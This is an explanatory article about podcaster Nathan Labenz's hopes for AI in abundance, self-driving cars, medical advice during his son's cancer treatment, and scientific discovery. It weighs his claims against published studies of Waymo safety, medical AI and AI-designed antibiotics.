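# Nathan Labenz's hopes for AI in medicine and science

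## Who Nathan Labenz is and the future he hopes for

Nathan Labenz is an American technology entrepreneur who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast about artificial intelligence. He releases about eight episodes a month, many of them long interviews with researchers, company founders and investors. His title on the podcast's website is "AI Scout and Podcast Host". He hopes that AI will bring expert help, cures and material comfort to nearly everyone, but also thinks it could end in catastrophe.

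Before the podcast, he founded and ran Waymark, whose software makes video advertisements for small businesses. In a 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Zooming Out on AI, from the Nick Halaris Show*, he traced his interest in AI to about 2006, when he came across Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that people might lose control of it. Labenz thought of this as he did asteroid strikes, as an unlikely danger that somebody ought to watch for. Then he found that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write first drafts of Waymark's scripts, and he noticed that a single design, the transformer, was also driving progress in computer vision and synthetic speech. He handed the company to a colleague so he could study AI full time. He also joined the "red team" that looked for ways to abuse GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. GPT-4 was then a frontier model, meaning one of the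 most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

Labenz often says in interviews that "the scarcest resource is a positive vision for the future." Many people can describe how AI might go wrong, but he complains that hardly anyone, himself included, can describe an ordinary good day in a world where AI does most of the work, or the social contract such a world would need. He gives some credit to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is AI Stalling Out?*, recorded in 2025, he remarked on how little detail any of the heads of AI companies offer, and suggested that writing hopeful fiction might be one of the most valuable things anyone could do.

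Labenz's own attempt at a vision of the future has three parts: expert advice for everyone, especially medical advice, much faster scientific discovery, including cures for most diseases, and material abundance. He described it most fully in a conversation with Beatrice Erkers, which The Existential Hope Podcast published on 30 September 2025 as *Nathan Labenz on What the Best-Case Scenarios for AI are*. He re-released the conversation on his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, on 12 November as *My Positive Vision for the AI Future, from the Existential Hope Podcast*. His podcast carries advertising from AI companies, including Google, whose AI Studio sponsored the re-release.

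### Abundance

Labenz named his podcast by analogy with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and he bases much of his argument on that analogy. Before machines, he says, 80 or 90% of people grew food. In rich countries the figure is now about 2%. He expects the same to happen to cognitive labour, the reading, writing, calculating and deciding that fill most office jobs. He told Erkers that the AI of 2025 was already powerful enough to automate most of it, even if progress stopped that day. The remaining work was "plumbing", which meant connecting the models to the right tools and putting companies' data into a form the models could use. He estimated this would take five to ten years, then said it would probably take longer because he tends to underestimate such things.

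On this account, much of the abundance could arrive without superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Labenz says he has no idea how anyone would control superintelligence.

Labenz's claim about existing AI is a judgement that draws on his experience at Waymark, and he offers no count of occupations or tasks to support it. Waymark's customers used to browse templates, write a script, pick photographs and order a voice-over, which cost $100 and took days. The customer's own share of the work often took an hour. With generative AI, the customer supplies a web address and a sentence or so, and gets a finished 30-second advertisement in half a minute. Waymark roughly doubled its business in 2023 while breaking even. Labenz told Halaris that this before-and-after is a decent guide to everything in life. But advertising may be an unusually favourable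 example, because customers can see at once whether an advertisement will do and try again if it won't, whereas mistakes in a tax return or an engineering drawing can go unnoticed for months.

Labenz expects automation to bring abundance by lowering prices. In the 2024 interview he predicted a huge "consumer surplus", the gap between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they actually pay, as services come to cost under one per cent of today's price. That is conceivable where the price is almost entirely for an expert's time. Physical goods are harder, as one of his own examples shows. He had interviewed a company whose robots pack prepared meals, and had learned that 70% of the labour cost of such meals comes from putting the food into trays. People do this job in near-freezing rooms, at a scoop every three seconds. A robot that packed for free would spare them that work, but buyers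 would still have to pay for the ingredients and the other 30% of the labour.

He expects all this to spread quickly. Electrifying the United States took about 60 years, from 1880 to 1940, because somebody had to run wires to every house. The wires that deliver AI are already there, so when a developer upgrades a model, everyone can get the new version at once.

Labenz also expects the benefits to be unusually equal. He likes to cite Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the film star drink the same Coca-Cola as everybody else, and that no amount of money buys a better one. When he used it in 2024, he pointed out that GPT-4o, which he considered the best model in the world, was free to anyone. But he worried about ownership. OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data centre, and he thought near-equal access, perhaps even near-equal consumption, might come with extreme inequality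 of power and control. By September 2025 he had also qualified the claim about access, telling Erkers that AI would not be quite like Coke because there would probably be very high-powered systems that most people do not need from day to day. But he extended his hope for equality to experiences, suggesting that virtual reality, perhaps combined with brain implants like Neuralink's, could give everyone the adventurous life that only a few can now afford.

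Labenz also discussed leisure in *AI AMA*, a listeners' question-and-answer episode of The Cognitive Revolution that he recorded in the winter of 2024–25, between Donald Trump's election and inauguration. He imagined the working week shrinking to four days, then three, then two, and asked what people would do with five days off a week. He does not worry much that they would lose their sense of purpose. In small, informal surveys of people around him, the overwhelming majority said they would stop doing their jobs if the money kept coming, though the question was hypothetical. The historical record is less encouraging. As Labenz himself recalled to Erkers, John Maynard Keynes predicted nearly a century ago that people would by now be working 15 hours a week. People still work more than that, so growing output has evidently not been enough to produce that much leisure.

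Labenz also hopes for longer lives in good health and for cheap electricity. He no longer finds it far-fetched that medicine could reach "escape velocity", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's idea that life expectancy might one day rise by more than a year every year. His hope for electricity has little to do with AI. He says bills could be a tenth of their present size "if we just built some power plants". He blames a failure of public ambition, and points to France, which built nuclear plants decades ago and has plentiful low-carbon electricity as a result. The French case supports him on supply and emissions, but he gave no French price to back the figure of a tenth, and household bills cover the cost of the grid as well as the power stations.

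The energy example matters to him because it shows how a society can have a technology and go without its benefits. In the question-and-answer episode, a listener asked for his "p utopia", the hopeful counterpart to p(doom), the probability people in AI assign to catastrophe. Labenz declined to give a number. He said it was hard to see how the technology for abundance would fail to arrive, especially with robotics improving so fast, but that the social contract was much harder to predict. Teachers' unions might keep AI out of classrooms and doctors might keep it out of hospitals, until people had superb video games but the same scarcity as before in the real world. He would call that a human failure, not a technological one. By the time he spoke to Erkers, he had more concrete requests, and he wanted politicians to take them up. He asked why nobody runs for office on five ways to make daily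 life better, and included self-driving cars on his own list.

### Self-driving cars

Labenz has wanted self-driving cars since he was a child in the back seat, annoyed at red lights with nobody coming the other way. On his first ride with Waymo, the driverless taxi service that began as a Google project, the car drove so well that he was checking his phone within five minutes. He would like a car with a bed so he could sleep through the four-hour trip to his grandmother's. He also expects self-driving to bring 30,000 fewer road deaths a year in the United States. Self-driving already has a long track record to check, unlike most of the future he hopes for.

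Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares them with human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same places, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because roughly one in three injury crashes is never reported to police. On that basis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury (0.67 per million miles against 3.77) and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The second figure is based on small numbers, about three crashes compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025. It also found significantly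 fewer injury crashes, with the largest reduction, 96%, at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Until federal rules changed in June 2025, driverless-car companies had to report scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report, so a raw comparison for those years would be unfair to them. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the written accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies' cars, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or possibly in 22% of cases. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles. That was 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had over 222 billion miles in the same cities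 and years, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, on a small sample, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher. For injury crashes alone, the overall reduction was 81%, almost exactly what Waymo now claims from more recent data and a different method.

So Labenz was right that these cars are much safer than human drivers where they operate. But the mileage in the IIHS study comes from Waymo, and no other company publishes enough data to calculate a rate, so the finding applies only to Waymo. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars also keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Both Waymo and the institute left freeways out of their comparisons, though Labenz would presumably be on a freeway while he slept on the way to his grandmother's. Saving the 30,000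 lives he cites depends on the safety record carrying over to fast roads and to the country at large. The crash figures also don't measure cost. Labenz told Erkers that a Waymo ride in San Francisco sold for quite a bit more than an Uber, so although the service is better, it isn't yet abundant.

### Who gets the abundance

In the 2025 conversation on whether AI was stalling, Labenz said he hoped for unlimited private drivers but admitted that there is no great plan for the five million people who now drive for a living. If they retrain as programmers, they will join ten million others, nine million of whom AI may make superfluous. The farming analogy is weakest here, because people who left the land had factories to go to, and their descendants had offices. Labenz's best guess is that displaced workers will move into caring work, along with a kind of teaching in which AI delivers the lessons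 and adults encourage the pupils. He doubts that there is enough of this work for everyone, and he has noticed that people often rate an AI doctor's bedside manner above a human one's. Waymark has seen the problem on a small scale. It still offers human voice-overs, but orders for them have dropped sharply.

The objection goes beyond lost jobs. Labenz mentioned three phrases that had come into use within a few months of one another, "gradual disempowerment", "the intelligence curse" and "the abundance trap", and he saw them all as expressing roughly the same argument. Governments and companies invest in people partly because they need them. A state that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, and workers who can withhold their labour have some say in how the proceeds are divided. If AI does the work, the state has less reason to invest in its citizens,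 and workers have less bargaining power. Output could rise enormously while most people lost their claim on it, even if nobody intended that.

Labenz usually answers pessimism about politics by pointing to growth. He thinks democracies hold together because there is a little more every year, so everybody can feel they are winning. But this objection is about how the total is divided, so growth does not answer it. The answer he hears most often from technologists is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and he credits OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with paying for experiments on it. A basic income would feed people but leave them dependent on whoever controls the machines and the budget, which is the inequality of power Labenz described in 2024. A scheme he mentioned to Erkers comes closer to answering the objection. People would contribute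 to training an AI model and in return own a claim on what it later earns. He called the scheme fascinating but pointed out that widely held AI also makes it easier for somebody to build a biological weapon.

In 2024 Labenz said that we don't have a great idea of what the new contract should be. In the conversation with Erkers, he raised the question of what people will do once AI handles most cognitive work, and at first answered, "I don't know". The lack of an answer threatens the abundance itself as well as its fair division. He said in the question-and-answer episode that people will happily let go of most work if they believe their needs will be met, but will fight to protect their jobs if they think they won't eat without them. By 2025 he could point to Senator Josh Hawley's proposal to ban self-driving cars as an example.

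## AI as a medical adviser

Labenz has relied on medical advice more than any of the other services he hopes will become cheap. In 2024 Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, asked him what would most surprise people about existing AI. He answered that it could outperform doctors on some of their core tasks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*, his main example was differential diagnosis, in which a doctor works out which conditions could explain a patient's symptoms. Other doctors had judged the AI's answers to be better. He added that some of these experiments used a text chat, which gave the AI less information than a doctor would have, and that nobody had yet shown a model could follow one patient through a long series of appointments.

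Even so, he said he would not go through a serious illness without consulting "my suite of AI doctors". He uses "AI doctor" to mean a general AI model acting as a medical adviser, which can reason and explain but cannot examine, prescribe or operate. He also thought free access to one could become part of a right to health care. He argued that if Britain provides care to all its citizens, it will soon look odd for that care to exclude an AI they can consult whenever they like.

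### A blood test and four models

Labenz's son developed cancer in the autumn of 2025, a story Labenz told in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the Cancer Journey*, released on 17 November. After the boy had several weeks of pains that moved around his body, an emergency department ran blood tests. Everything looked normal except lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), which cells release when they die. His LDH was about 1,500, roughly three times the normal level. A fast-growing cancer can cause that, but so can a damaged sample, because blood cells that break apart in the tube also release LDH. The laboratory had noted such damage. The doctors repeated the test, got the same number with the same note, and attributed the high value to the sample. They told the family they had ruled out anything life-threatening.

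Back home, Labenz copied each result out of the hospital's patient portal as text, because he wasn't sure the models would do as well with screenshots. He wrote a history of the symptoms, including the hospital's explanation of the LDH. Then he pasted the same long prompt into four frontier models: GPT-5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4. The replies differed in tone but agreed that a damaged sample would raise LDH, though probably not by that much, so the child needed a proper medical work-up within 24 to 48 hours. They also agreed that leukaemia was the first thing to rule out, even if it wasn't the most likely cause. But Claude's reply treated leukaemia as the probable cause, in language that gave Labenz what he called a mild panic attack.

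The family also gave the ordinary version of GPT-5 screenshots of the portal, which showed the laboratory's note beside the result. GPT-5 repeated the hospital's mistake, discounting the LDH and finding everything else normal. A parent who had seen only that answer would have been falsely reassured a second time. Labenz concluded that people should pay for the strongest model and ask several times, presenting the information in different ways. His comparison can't show whether the model or the presentation mattered, because both changed together.

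It is hard to say how much the warning changed. The hospital had already told the family to see their paediatrician, who thought the pains would probably pass but arranged an oncology appointment for the next morning, to be safe. The oncologist at first suspected an autoimmune illness. Then she pressed on the child's lower left abdomen and he recoiled, as he had when the paediatrician touched the same spot the day before. She ordered an ultrasound, which showed a mass. The decisive clue came from a physical examination, and Labenz regrets never asking a model to talk him through one at home.

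The models did no better than the doctors at naming the cancer. Both at first favoured neuroblastoma, which the doctors expected to change over weeks or months. The AI estimates were about 30% for neuroblastoma and 25% for lymphoma. Labenz faults the doctors for settling on the most likely explanation when another was almost as likely and required faster action. But he also chose to wait over a weekend for a scheduled MRI scan. After the biopsy, the surgeon was sure it was not neuroblastoma. As the child grew visibly weaker, the oncologist agreed to start chemotherapy before the final pathology report. The disease was Burkitt lymphoma, which the doctors reclassified as Burkitt leukaemia once they found it in the bone marrow. It is one of the fastest-growing and most treatable cancers, and can double in as little as 24 hours. The first phase of chemotherapy shrank the main tumour by about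 80%.

### At the bedside

The hospital drew blood every six hours. In the first ten days of treatment, Labenz exported the results nearly 20 times and gave them to GPT-5 Pro in one long-running conversation, along with notes on symptoms and drugs, and asked whether the doctors had missed anything. They mostly hadn't, but GPT-5 Pro tended to advise replacing calcium and magnesium sooner, running more tests, and waiting before treating a blood pressure reading just over the threshold. Labenz pressed the doctors about the minerals and thinks he may have got the replacement started a little earlier. He agreed to the blood pressure treatment after listening to the doctor.

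Labenz says he mainly gained understanding and reassurance. He began with no knowledge of the disease, and within about a week he could question specialists about it. The models' answers consistently indicated that any good centre would follow the same treatment protocol, so he saw no need to move his son to another city. The models also helped him respond to a slightly raised mould count in his basement after a flood. Mould is dangerous during chemotherapy, which suppresses the immune system. Oncologists don't usually interpret air samples and mould contractors don't know oncology, but GPT-5 Pro could consider the air tests and the medical records together. Labenz settled on eight to ten air filters, and perhaps a few days away while contractors worked on the basement.

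All this took much skill and work. He asked GPT-5 Pro to condense the long conversation into a handover note for an imaginary new doctor, a dense couple of thousand words that he could use elsewhere. With the scan and pathology reports added, his prompts approached 100 pages. Some of the most important results reached him only on paper, so he photographed them. He found Gemini 2.5 Pro the best at transcribing the photographs, but it still made mistakes in awkward tables, and he warned listeners to check every line.

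### Watching for a relapse

Labenz departed furthest from his doctors' advice on what to do after treatment. Relapses of Burkitt leukaemia usually occur within six months, and most children who relapse die. As he understood it, the usual monitoring was a monthly blood draw and a scan every three months. He thought this was inadequate because most relapses are found only when the patient falls ill.

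A model that he believed to be an early version of Gemini 3 suggested a ctDNA test, which checks the blood for fragments of tumour DNA to look for cancer too small to show on a scan. A laboratory first takes a genetic fingerprint from a piece of the original tumour, then searches later blood samples for a match. Mendelspod's *Next-Gen MRD Testing* (2025), an interview with the founders of a company that develops such tests, describes the "ultimate goal" as catching a relapse before any scan could detect it.

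Neither of the two oncologists Labenz consulted recommended ctDNA testing. His son's oncologist said it wasn't standard. The other, a friend, said it was unproven and asked what he would do with a positive result. Labenz gave her view less weight because she works mostly with solid tumours. He reasoned that if doctors began a second round of treatment while there was very little cancer, the newer immune therapies would have milder side effects and fewer cancer cells could evolve resistance. He planned to register with leading cancer centres in advance so that treatment could start two days after a positive test. His reasoning is biologically plausible, but he acknowledged that doctors would often say no data prove it, and he named no study in which ctDNA testing had helped children with Burkitt lymphoma live longer.

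Because the disease grows so fast, early warning is valuable but short. Suppose the test could detect a relapse a thousand times smaller than one that makes a child ill. Growing a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, so at one doubling a day the test could give at most ten days' notice. A monthly test would miss that window about two times in three, and waiting for laboratory results would shorten the notice further. A slower relapse would allow more time, but catching the fastest ones would require a test every week or so. More tests mean more chances of a false positive, which could put a healthy child through another biopsy or even a toxic treatment.

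### What the advice cost

Labenz was paying $200 a month for GPT-5 Pro. ChatGPT estimated for him that his insurer would pay $500,000 to $1.25 million for six months of treatment. The subscription cost $1,200 over the same length of time, or about 0.1% to 0.24% of that estimate. In August 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM*, he put the cost of the treatment at about a million dollars. He said he would gladly have paid $10,000 a month for the subscription, which over six months is nearly $59,000 more than he paid.

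AI advice was cheap compared with cancer care, but it replaced none of that care, so the family's insurer still had to pay the full bill. Labenz thinks the AI held costs down by helping to prevent complications and an unnecessary move to a more expensive centre, though he has no figure for either. The extra tests that GPT-5 Pro kept suggesting would have raised costs.

### False alarms and the right to try

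An adviser that flags every warning sign will also raise many false alarms. Labenz puts the number of Burkitt lymphoma cases in the United States at just over a thousand a year, whereas most children get sore knees and stomach aches. A paediatrician who expects such pains to pass is nearly always right. If every family whose child had these pains asked four chatbots and went to hospital on the most worrying answer, the clinics would fill with healthy children.

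Medical advice from AI can also cause anxiety. Labenz mostly stopped using Claude during the crisis because its first reply had frightened him, though he later wondered whether he had needed the fright. In *Using AI to Fight Cancer* (2025), he and the writer Robert Wright discussed the risk of falling into "anxiety rabbit holes". For Labenz, though, AI mostly eased anxiety. He imagines that without it he would have spent those weeks searching Google in a constant panic.

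The experience also left him angry about the rules that limit what patients may try. A "right to try" usually means a patient's legal freedom to use treatments that regulators have not yet approved, but Labenz uses the phrase more broadly, for patients directing more of their own care. He expects millions of patients to come to doctors with plans they have made with AI, and some of these plans to be better than the standard of care, the treatment the medical profession accepts as proper for a condition. Courts judge negligence against that standard, so a doctor who departs from it risks a lawsuit, even when the departure would suit the patient. Labenz would protect doctors who depart from it with good reason, after taking proper steps such as having an AI review the case. He also wants hospitals to release patients' data promptly and in a usable form.

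By early 2026 Labenz was proposing that patients get access to unproven treatments in exchange for sharing their results, so that people and AI could learn from them. He put this to Karan Singhal, the head of health AI at OpenAI, in *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution released on 25 February. Singhal liked the idea of patients sharing more data but defended clinical trials as "battle-tested". He added that many trials fail because they can't recruit enough eligible patients, a problem that better-connected records could ease.

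The results from Labenz's scheme would be hard to interpret. People who choose an experimental drug may be sicker, richer or more determined than those who don't. Without a comparison group, nobody could tell whether the drug or one of those differences explained their outcomes. Trying the drug would leave some patients worse off, especially if they gave up a treatment that works.

The existing medical system served Labenz's son well. Labenz trusted the chemotherapy because it had a long record of success. When he asked the Gemini model about gentler or newer alternatives, its advice was to follow the protocol and save the other ideas for a relapse. He accepted that he had found nothing better than the standard of care. His son also received an immunotherapy whose clinical trial, by Labenz's account, ended early for ethical reasons. The therapy worked, although it wiped out healthy B cells,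 a type of immune cell, along with the cancerous ones. The argument for a right to try unproven treatments is much stronger for patients with a poor prognosis and no proven treatment, and Labenz expects AI to help those patients most.

### How the models compare with senior doctors

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity?*, recorded in February 2026, Labenz said the latest models were "absolutely on the level of attending physicians", the senior doctors in charge of patients' care in American hospitals. He had told Singhal that over about a month of intensive hospital treatment, the models and the attending oncologist disagreed roughly half a dozen times, typically over something minor. With hindsight he scored the disagreements "six to four for the doctors", then said the doctors had probably been right two times out of three. He thought the doctors did better because they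 could see the child's breathing and colour, which the models couldn't.

Six disagreements are too few to settle the matter. If both sides were equally good, the doctors would still win at least four out of six about a third of the time. The family also usually followed the doctors' advice, so nobody found out where the models' advice would have led. Agreement between the models and the doctors is also weak evidence when an established protocol answers most of the questions, and Labenz himself said the case was perhaps not that hard as a matter of clinical judgement. By then he was running every set of results through ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and found they disagreed with one another even less than with the oncologist. However, all three were reading the same records and had probably learned from much the same medical literature, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among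 three independent experts.

Successful cases are also more likely to become podcast episodes. Labenz said he might not have recorded his if the prognosis had been bad, and a parent whom a chatbot had wrongly reassured would have even less reason to speak publicly. His case does show that in 2025 a member of the public could give ordinary hospital records to commercially available models and find a warning sign that a hospital had explained away. It would take studies of many people to measure how often that happens and how often the alarm is false.

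OpenAI's main yardstick is HealthBench, a test it published in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and more than 250 doctors helped write the roughly 49,000 criteria for marking the replies. These include whether a reply gives the key facts, expresses uncertainty properly and refers the user to a doctor when, and only when, necessary. An AI model marks the replies, and Singhal said it did so better than the average doctor. GPT-4o scored zero on the hardest version of the test, partly because OpenAI built that version from conversations that existing models had handled worst. By February 2026, OpenAI's best model had reached about 40% on it and its competitors' best about 20%.

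These scores are good evidence of rapid improvement but poor evidence that models match attending physicians, because they measure the quality of written replies and do not compare the models' care of a patient with a doctor's. OpenAI has also studied AI in clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Some clinicians had an AI assistant that flagged possible mistakes as they filled in the patient's record, and others worked without it. Singhal reported a statistically significant improvement in diagnosis and treatment. This result supports using AI as a check on a clinician, who has the training to decide which warnings to act on.

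Microsoft published a more direct comparison with doctors in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and described it the same month in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its MAI-DxO system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36%. The comparison was fairer than Microsoft's preliminary study of June 2025, in which physicians without reference materials scored about 20% and the AI up to 85.5%. The 2026 study also included more typical emergency cases, on which the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. This is much stronger evidence than Labenz's tally, but it concerns diagnosis by generalists, whereas his claim came from watching a specialist manage a known cancer at the bedside.

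Neither comparison tests what Labenz recommends to his neighbours, which is to ask a chatbot themselves. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial from Oxford, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using those models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

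The models in the trial are now old, and they include GPT-4o, which scored zero on the hard version of HealthBench. Singhal says newer models are much more likely to ask follow-up questions, which should help. But the models in the trial could already name the condition nearly every time. Users left out important details and often failed to pick the right suggestion out of the reply. Labenz, by contrast, had written out a full history, copied every test result and compared four answers, and he could also consult an oncologist friend.

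Universal access to AI advice, which he hoped for in 2024, is closer than widespread skill of that kind. By February 2026, 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI had begun to introduce ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records, and planned to offer it worldwide, free and without advertisements. Connecting the records would spare other parents the copying and pasting, but they would still have to describe the pain accurately and decide whether to believe the hospital or the chatbot.

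## AI and scientific discovery

An AI doctor can only recommend treatments that exist. Chemotherapy usually cures the cancer Labenz's son had, but many diseases have no comparable treatment, and Labenz hopes AI will change that. Introducing an early 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, he called it "extremely exciting" that we might "cure the majority of human diseases in the next decade". A few months earlier, he had told Erkers that curing all diseases still sounded "a bit hubristic perhaps", though it no longer seemed fantastical. His hope that life expectancy will rise by more than a year every year depends on the same advances.

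He bases this on AI's ability to "grok", or deeply understand, biology at many levels. A disease can begin with a change in one gene that alters a protein, then a cell, then an organ. Most researchers specialise in one of these levels, whereas a model can learn from data on all of them. Labenz also expects AI to go beyond what people already know, because developers increasingly reward models for correct answers as well as training them to imitate human text. He is not a biologist, and he studies the subject by sharing his screen with ChatGPT as he reads and asking it what the terms mean.

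### From target to trial

In the conversation with Erkers, which he re-released on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz used antibiotics to explain how AI speeds up the search for drugs. Researchers first choose a target, a part of the bacterium that it can't live without. A generative model then proposes a huge number of molecules that might disable the target. Researchers screen these in silico, or by computer simulation. One program estimates whether each molecule will bind to the target, and others check whether it might also bind to something else and do damage. Chemists make the few that look best, and biologists test those in dishes and then in animals. The molecules that pass go into clinical trials, which usually start with safety in a small group (phase 1), look for signs of benefit (phase 2) and end with large comparisons against a placebo or an existing drug (phase 3).

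Computers can do the early steps in hours or days, but the later ones need chemicals, animals and patients, and one slow step delays the whole process however fast the others become. As a rule of thumb, Labenz judges how soon AI will transform a field by asking "how closed is that loop and how fast can that feedback process spin?" The loop is the cycle of trying something, learning whether it worked and trying again. In software the cycle takes seconds, because faulty code produces an error message as soon as it runs. He had just seen a new agent from Replit, a programming tools company, that writes an application, tests it in a browser as a customer would and fixes whatever is broken. Developers train models in much the same way, by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. In medicine, the feedback that ultimately counts is that fewer people die, which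 Labenz said would "take a while".

In the 2026 episode, he borrowed Elon Musk's example of rockets. A launch is a clear test of whether a rocket flies, but nobody can afford to launch a million rockets and learn from the crashes. Clinical trials have the same problem, and their failures can hurt people.

Mathematics fits Labenz's rule well. AI solved several famous open problems in the field in 2026, and computers can check the proofs. An AI can work on a proof without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, so by the same rule these successes are a poor guide to how soon new cures will arrive.

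He thinks simulation can avoid some of the delay. Developers of self-driving cars train them on simulated scenes, such as a helicopter landing on the road ahead, that may never have appeared in their real data. But a simulation can only replace an experiment if it is accurate, and nobody can yet simulate a whole human body well enough to skip the trial.

### Two antibiotics

Labenz's favourite example of AI-driven discovery comes from James Collins's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He told Erkers that the group had just found multiple new antibiotics that work in new ways against resistant bacteria. He said such news would have been all anyone talked about when he was a child. Erkers, who follows the subject, had missed it. According to MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* (2025), resistant infections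 are associated with about five million deaths a year, and most of the few dozen antibiotics that American regulators have approved in the past 45 years are variants of older ones.

The study, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues' *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025), relied on years of laboratory data. The group had already tested about 39,000 compounds against each of two bacteria, *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, which causes gonorrhoea, and *Staphylococcus aureus*, whose resistant form is the hospital infection MRSA. A neural network trained on the results could estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, any new molecule's chance of stopping the bacteria from growing. Other networks estimated whether the molecule would poison human cells.

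For gonorrhoea, the researchers scored 45 million molecular fragments, chose a promising one and used two generative programs to build it into about 7.5 million complete molecules. For *S. aureus*, they used the programs to generate molecules freely, which produced another 29 million. They then filtered out molecules that looked toxic, too similar to existing antibiotics or too hard to make. Chemists made 24 of the more than 36 million designs, and seven stopped bacteria at doses lower than those that harmed human cells.

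The researchers tested the two best compounds in mice. NG1 reduced gonorrhoea bacteria about a thousandfold compared with a dummy treatment. DN1 reduced MRSA in skin wounds tenfold, about as much as fusidic acid, an antibiotic already in use. A tenfold reduction leaves a tenth of the bacteria alive, although MIT News wrote that DN1 could "clear" the infection. Only six to nine mice received each compound. The researchers applied both compounds directly to the infected tissue, starting two hours after infection in NG1's case. These results don't show that either compound would work as a pill, or against an infection that has spread through the body.

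Labenz remembered a "pretty high hit rate", though he added that he should look it up. Seven out of 24 is 29%, which supports his recollection. But that count excludes 16 other molecules in the same paper, built from a different fragment to attack *S. aureus*. Only one of them worked, weakly and at the highest concentration tested. Including them lowers the hit rate to eight out of 40, or 20%. When the group used its scoring networks to pick existing compounds containing promising fragments, 11% worked against gonorrhoea and 15% against *S. aureus*. The generative programs therefore did somewhat better, and they produced molecules that no library contained. Synthesis was a tighter bottleneck, as the team tried to make 27 of the 80 molecules on the gonorrhoea shortlist and succeeded with two.

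The study also differed from Labenz's description of the process. Krishnan and colleagues looked for anything that stopped the bacteria from growing, rather than starting with a target. Only later did they find evidence that NG1 blocks LptA, a protein that helps build the bacterium's outer membrane. No existing antibiotic attacks LptA. The researchers argue that searching this way makes it more likely to find drugs with new mechanisms.

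The method depended on a quick, cheap test that the laboratory could repeat 39,000 times for each bacterium. No such test exists for whether a drug will cure a patient without harming them. GARDP (2026), a non-profit that develops antibiotics, noted that good training data remain sparse for many of the properties a successful antibiotic needs. Collins has described similar limits, telling the *Financial Times* that the models are good at designing compounds that work "in a Petri dish".

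In August 2025, Phare Bio, a non-profit developer that Collins co-founded, was still modifying NG1 and DN1 to make them suitable for further testing. It aims to have 15 preclinical antibiotics, meaning ones not yet tested in people, by 2030. Labenz would like a "warp speed" programme for the new antibiotics, like the American government's push for COVID-19 vaccines. Money and faster approvals would help, but the compounds would first have to be ready for people to take.

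### A laboratory of AI agents

Labenz's other favourite example is the "virtual lab" built by James Zou's group at Stanford. He interviewed Zou in December 2024 for The Cognitive Revolution's *Breakthroughs in AI for Biology*, and the study appeared in *Nature* the following July. Labenz found the system so striking because general language models operated its specialised models, whereas the MIT scientists had operated theirs themselves.

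A human researcher sets up a "principal investigator" agent, named after the head of an academic laboratory, and gives it a scientific question. That agent assembles a team, which in this case included an immunologist, a machine-learning specialist, a biologist and a critic to look for errors, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists' get the job done quickly* (2025). All the agents are language models with different instructions, and their "meetings" are exchanges of text that take a few seconds or a minute. In McKinsey's *James Zou on integrating AI agents into biology R&D and drug discovery*, Zou said the system can hold several meetings in parallel, after which the lead agent reads the transcripts and works out a consensus. People choose the problem, comment on the plans and tell the agents how much money they have for experiments.

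Labenz told Erkers that humans supplied one or two per cent of the tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. PYMNTS's *Stanford AI Agents’ Lab Finds Promising COVID-19 Drug Leads in Days* described this as one per cent of "the work". But a token count is a poor measure of work, because a good research question takes only a sentence to state, and people still had to run the laboratory tests.

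The group asked the agents to design nanobodies, small proteins that work like antibodies, to bind to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents planned to modify four existing nanobodies. A language model trained on protein sequences evaluated possible mutations, AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each altered nanobody would fit against the virus, and the program Rosetta refined the result. The agents devised this method in a couple of days. Zou told BioProcess Online (2025) that his group could have needed weeks or months, and might not have found as good a solution.

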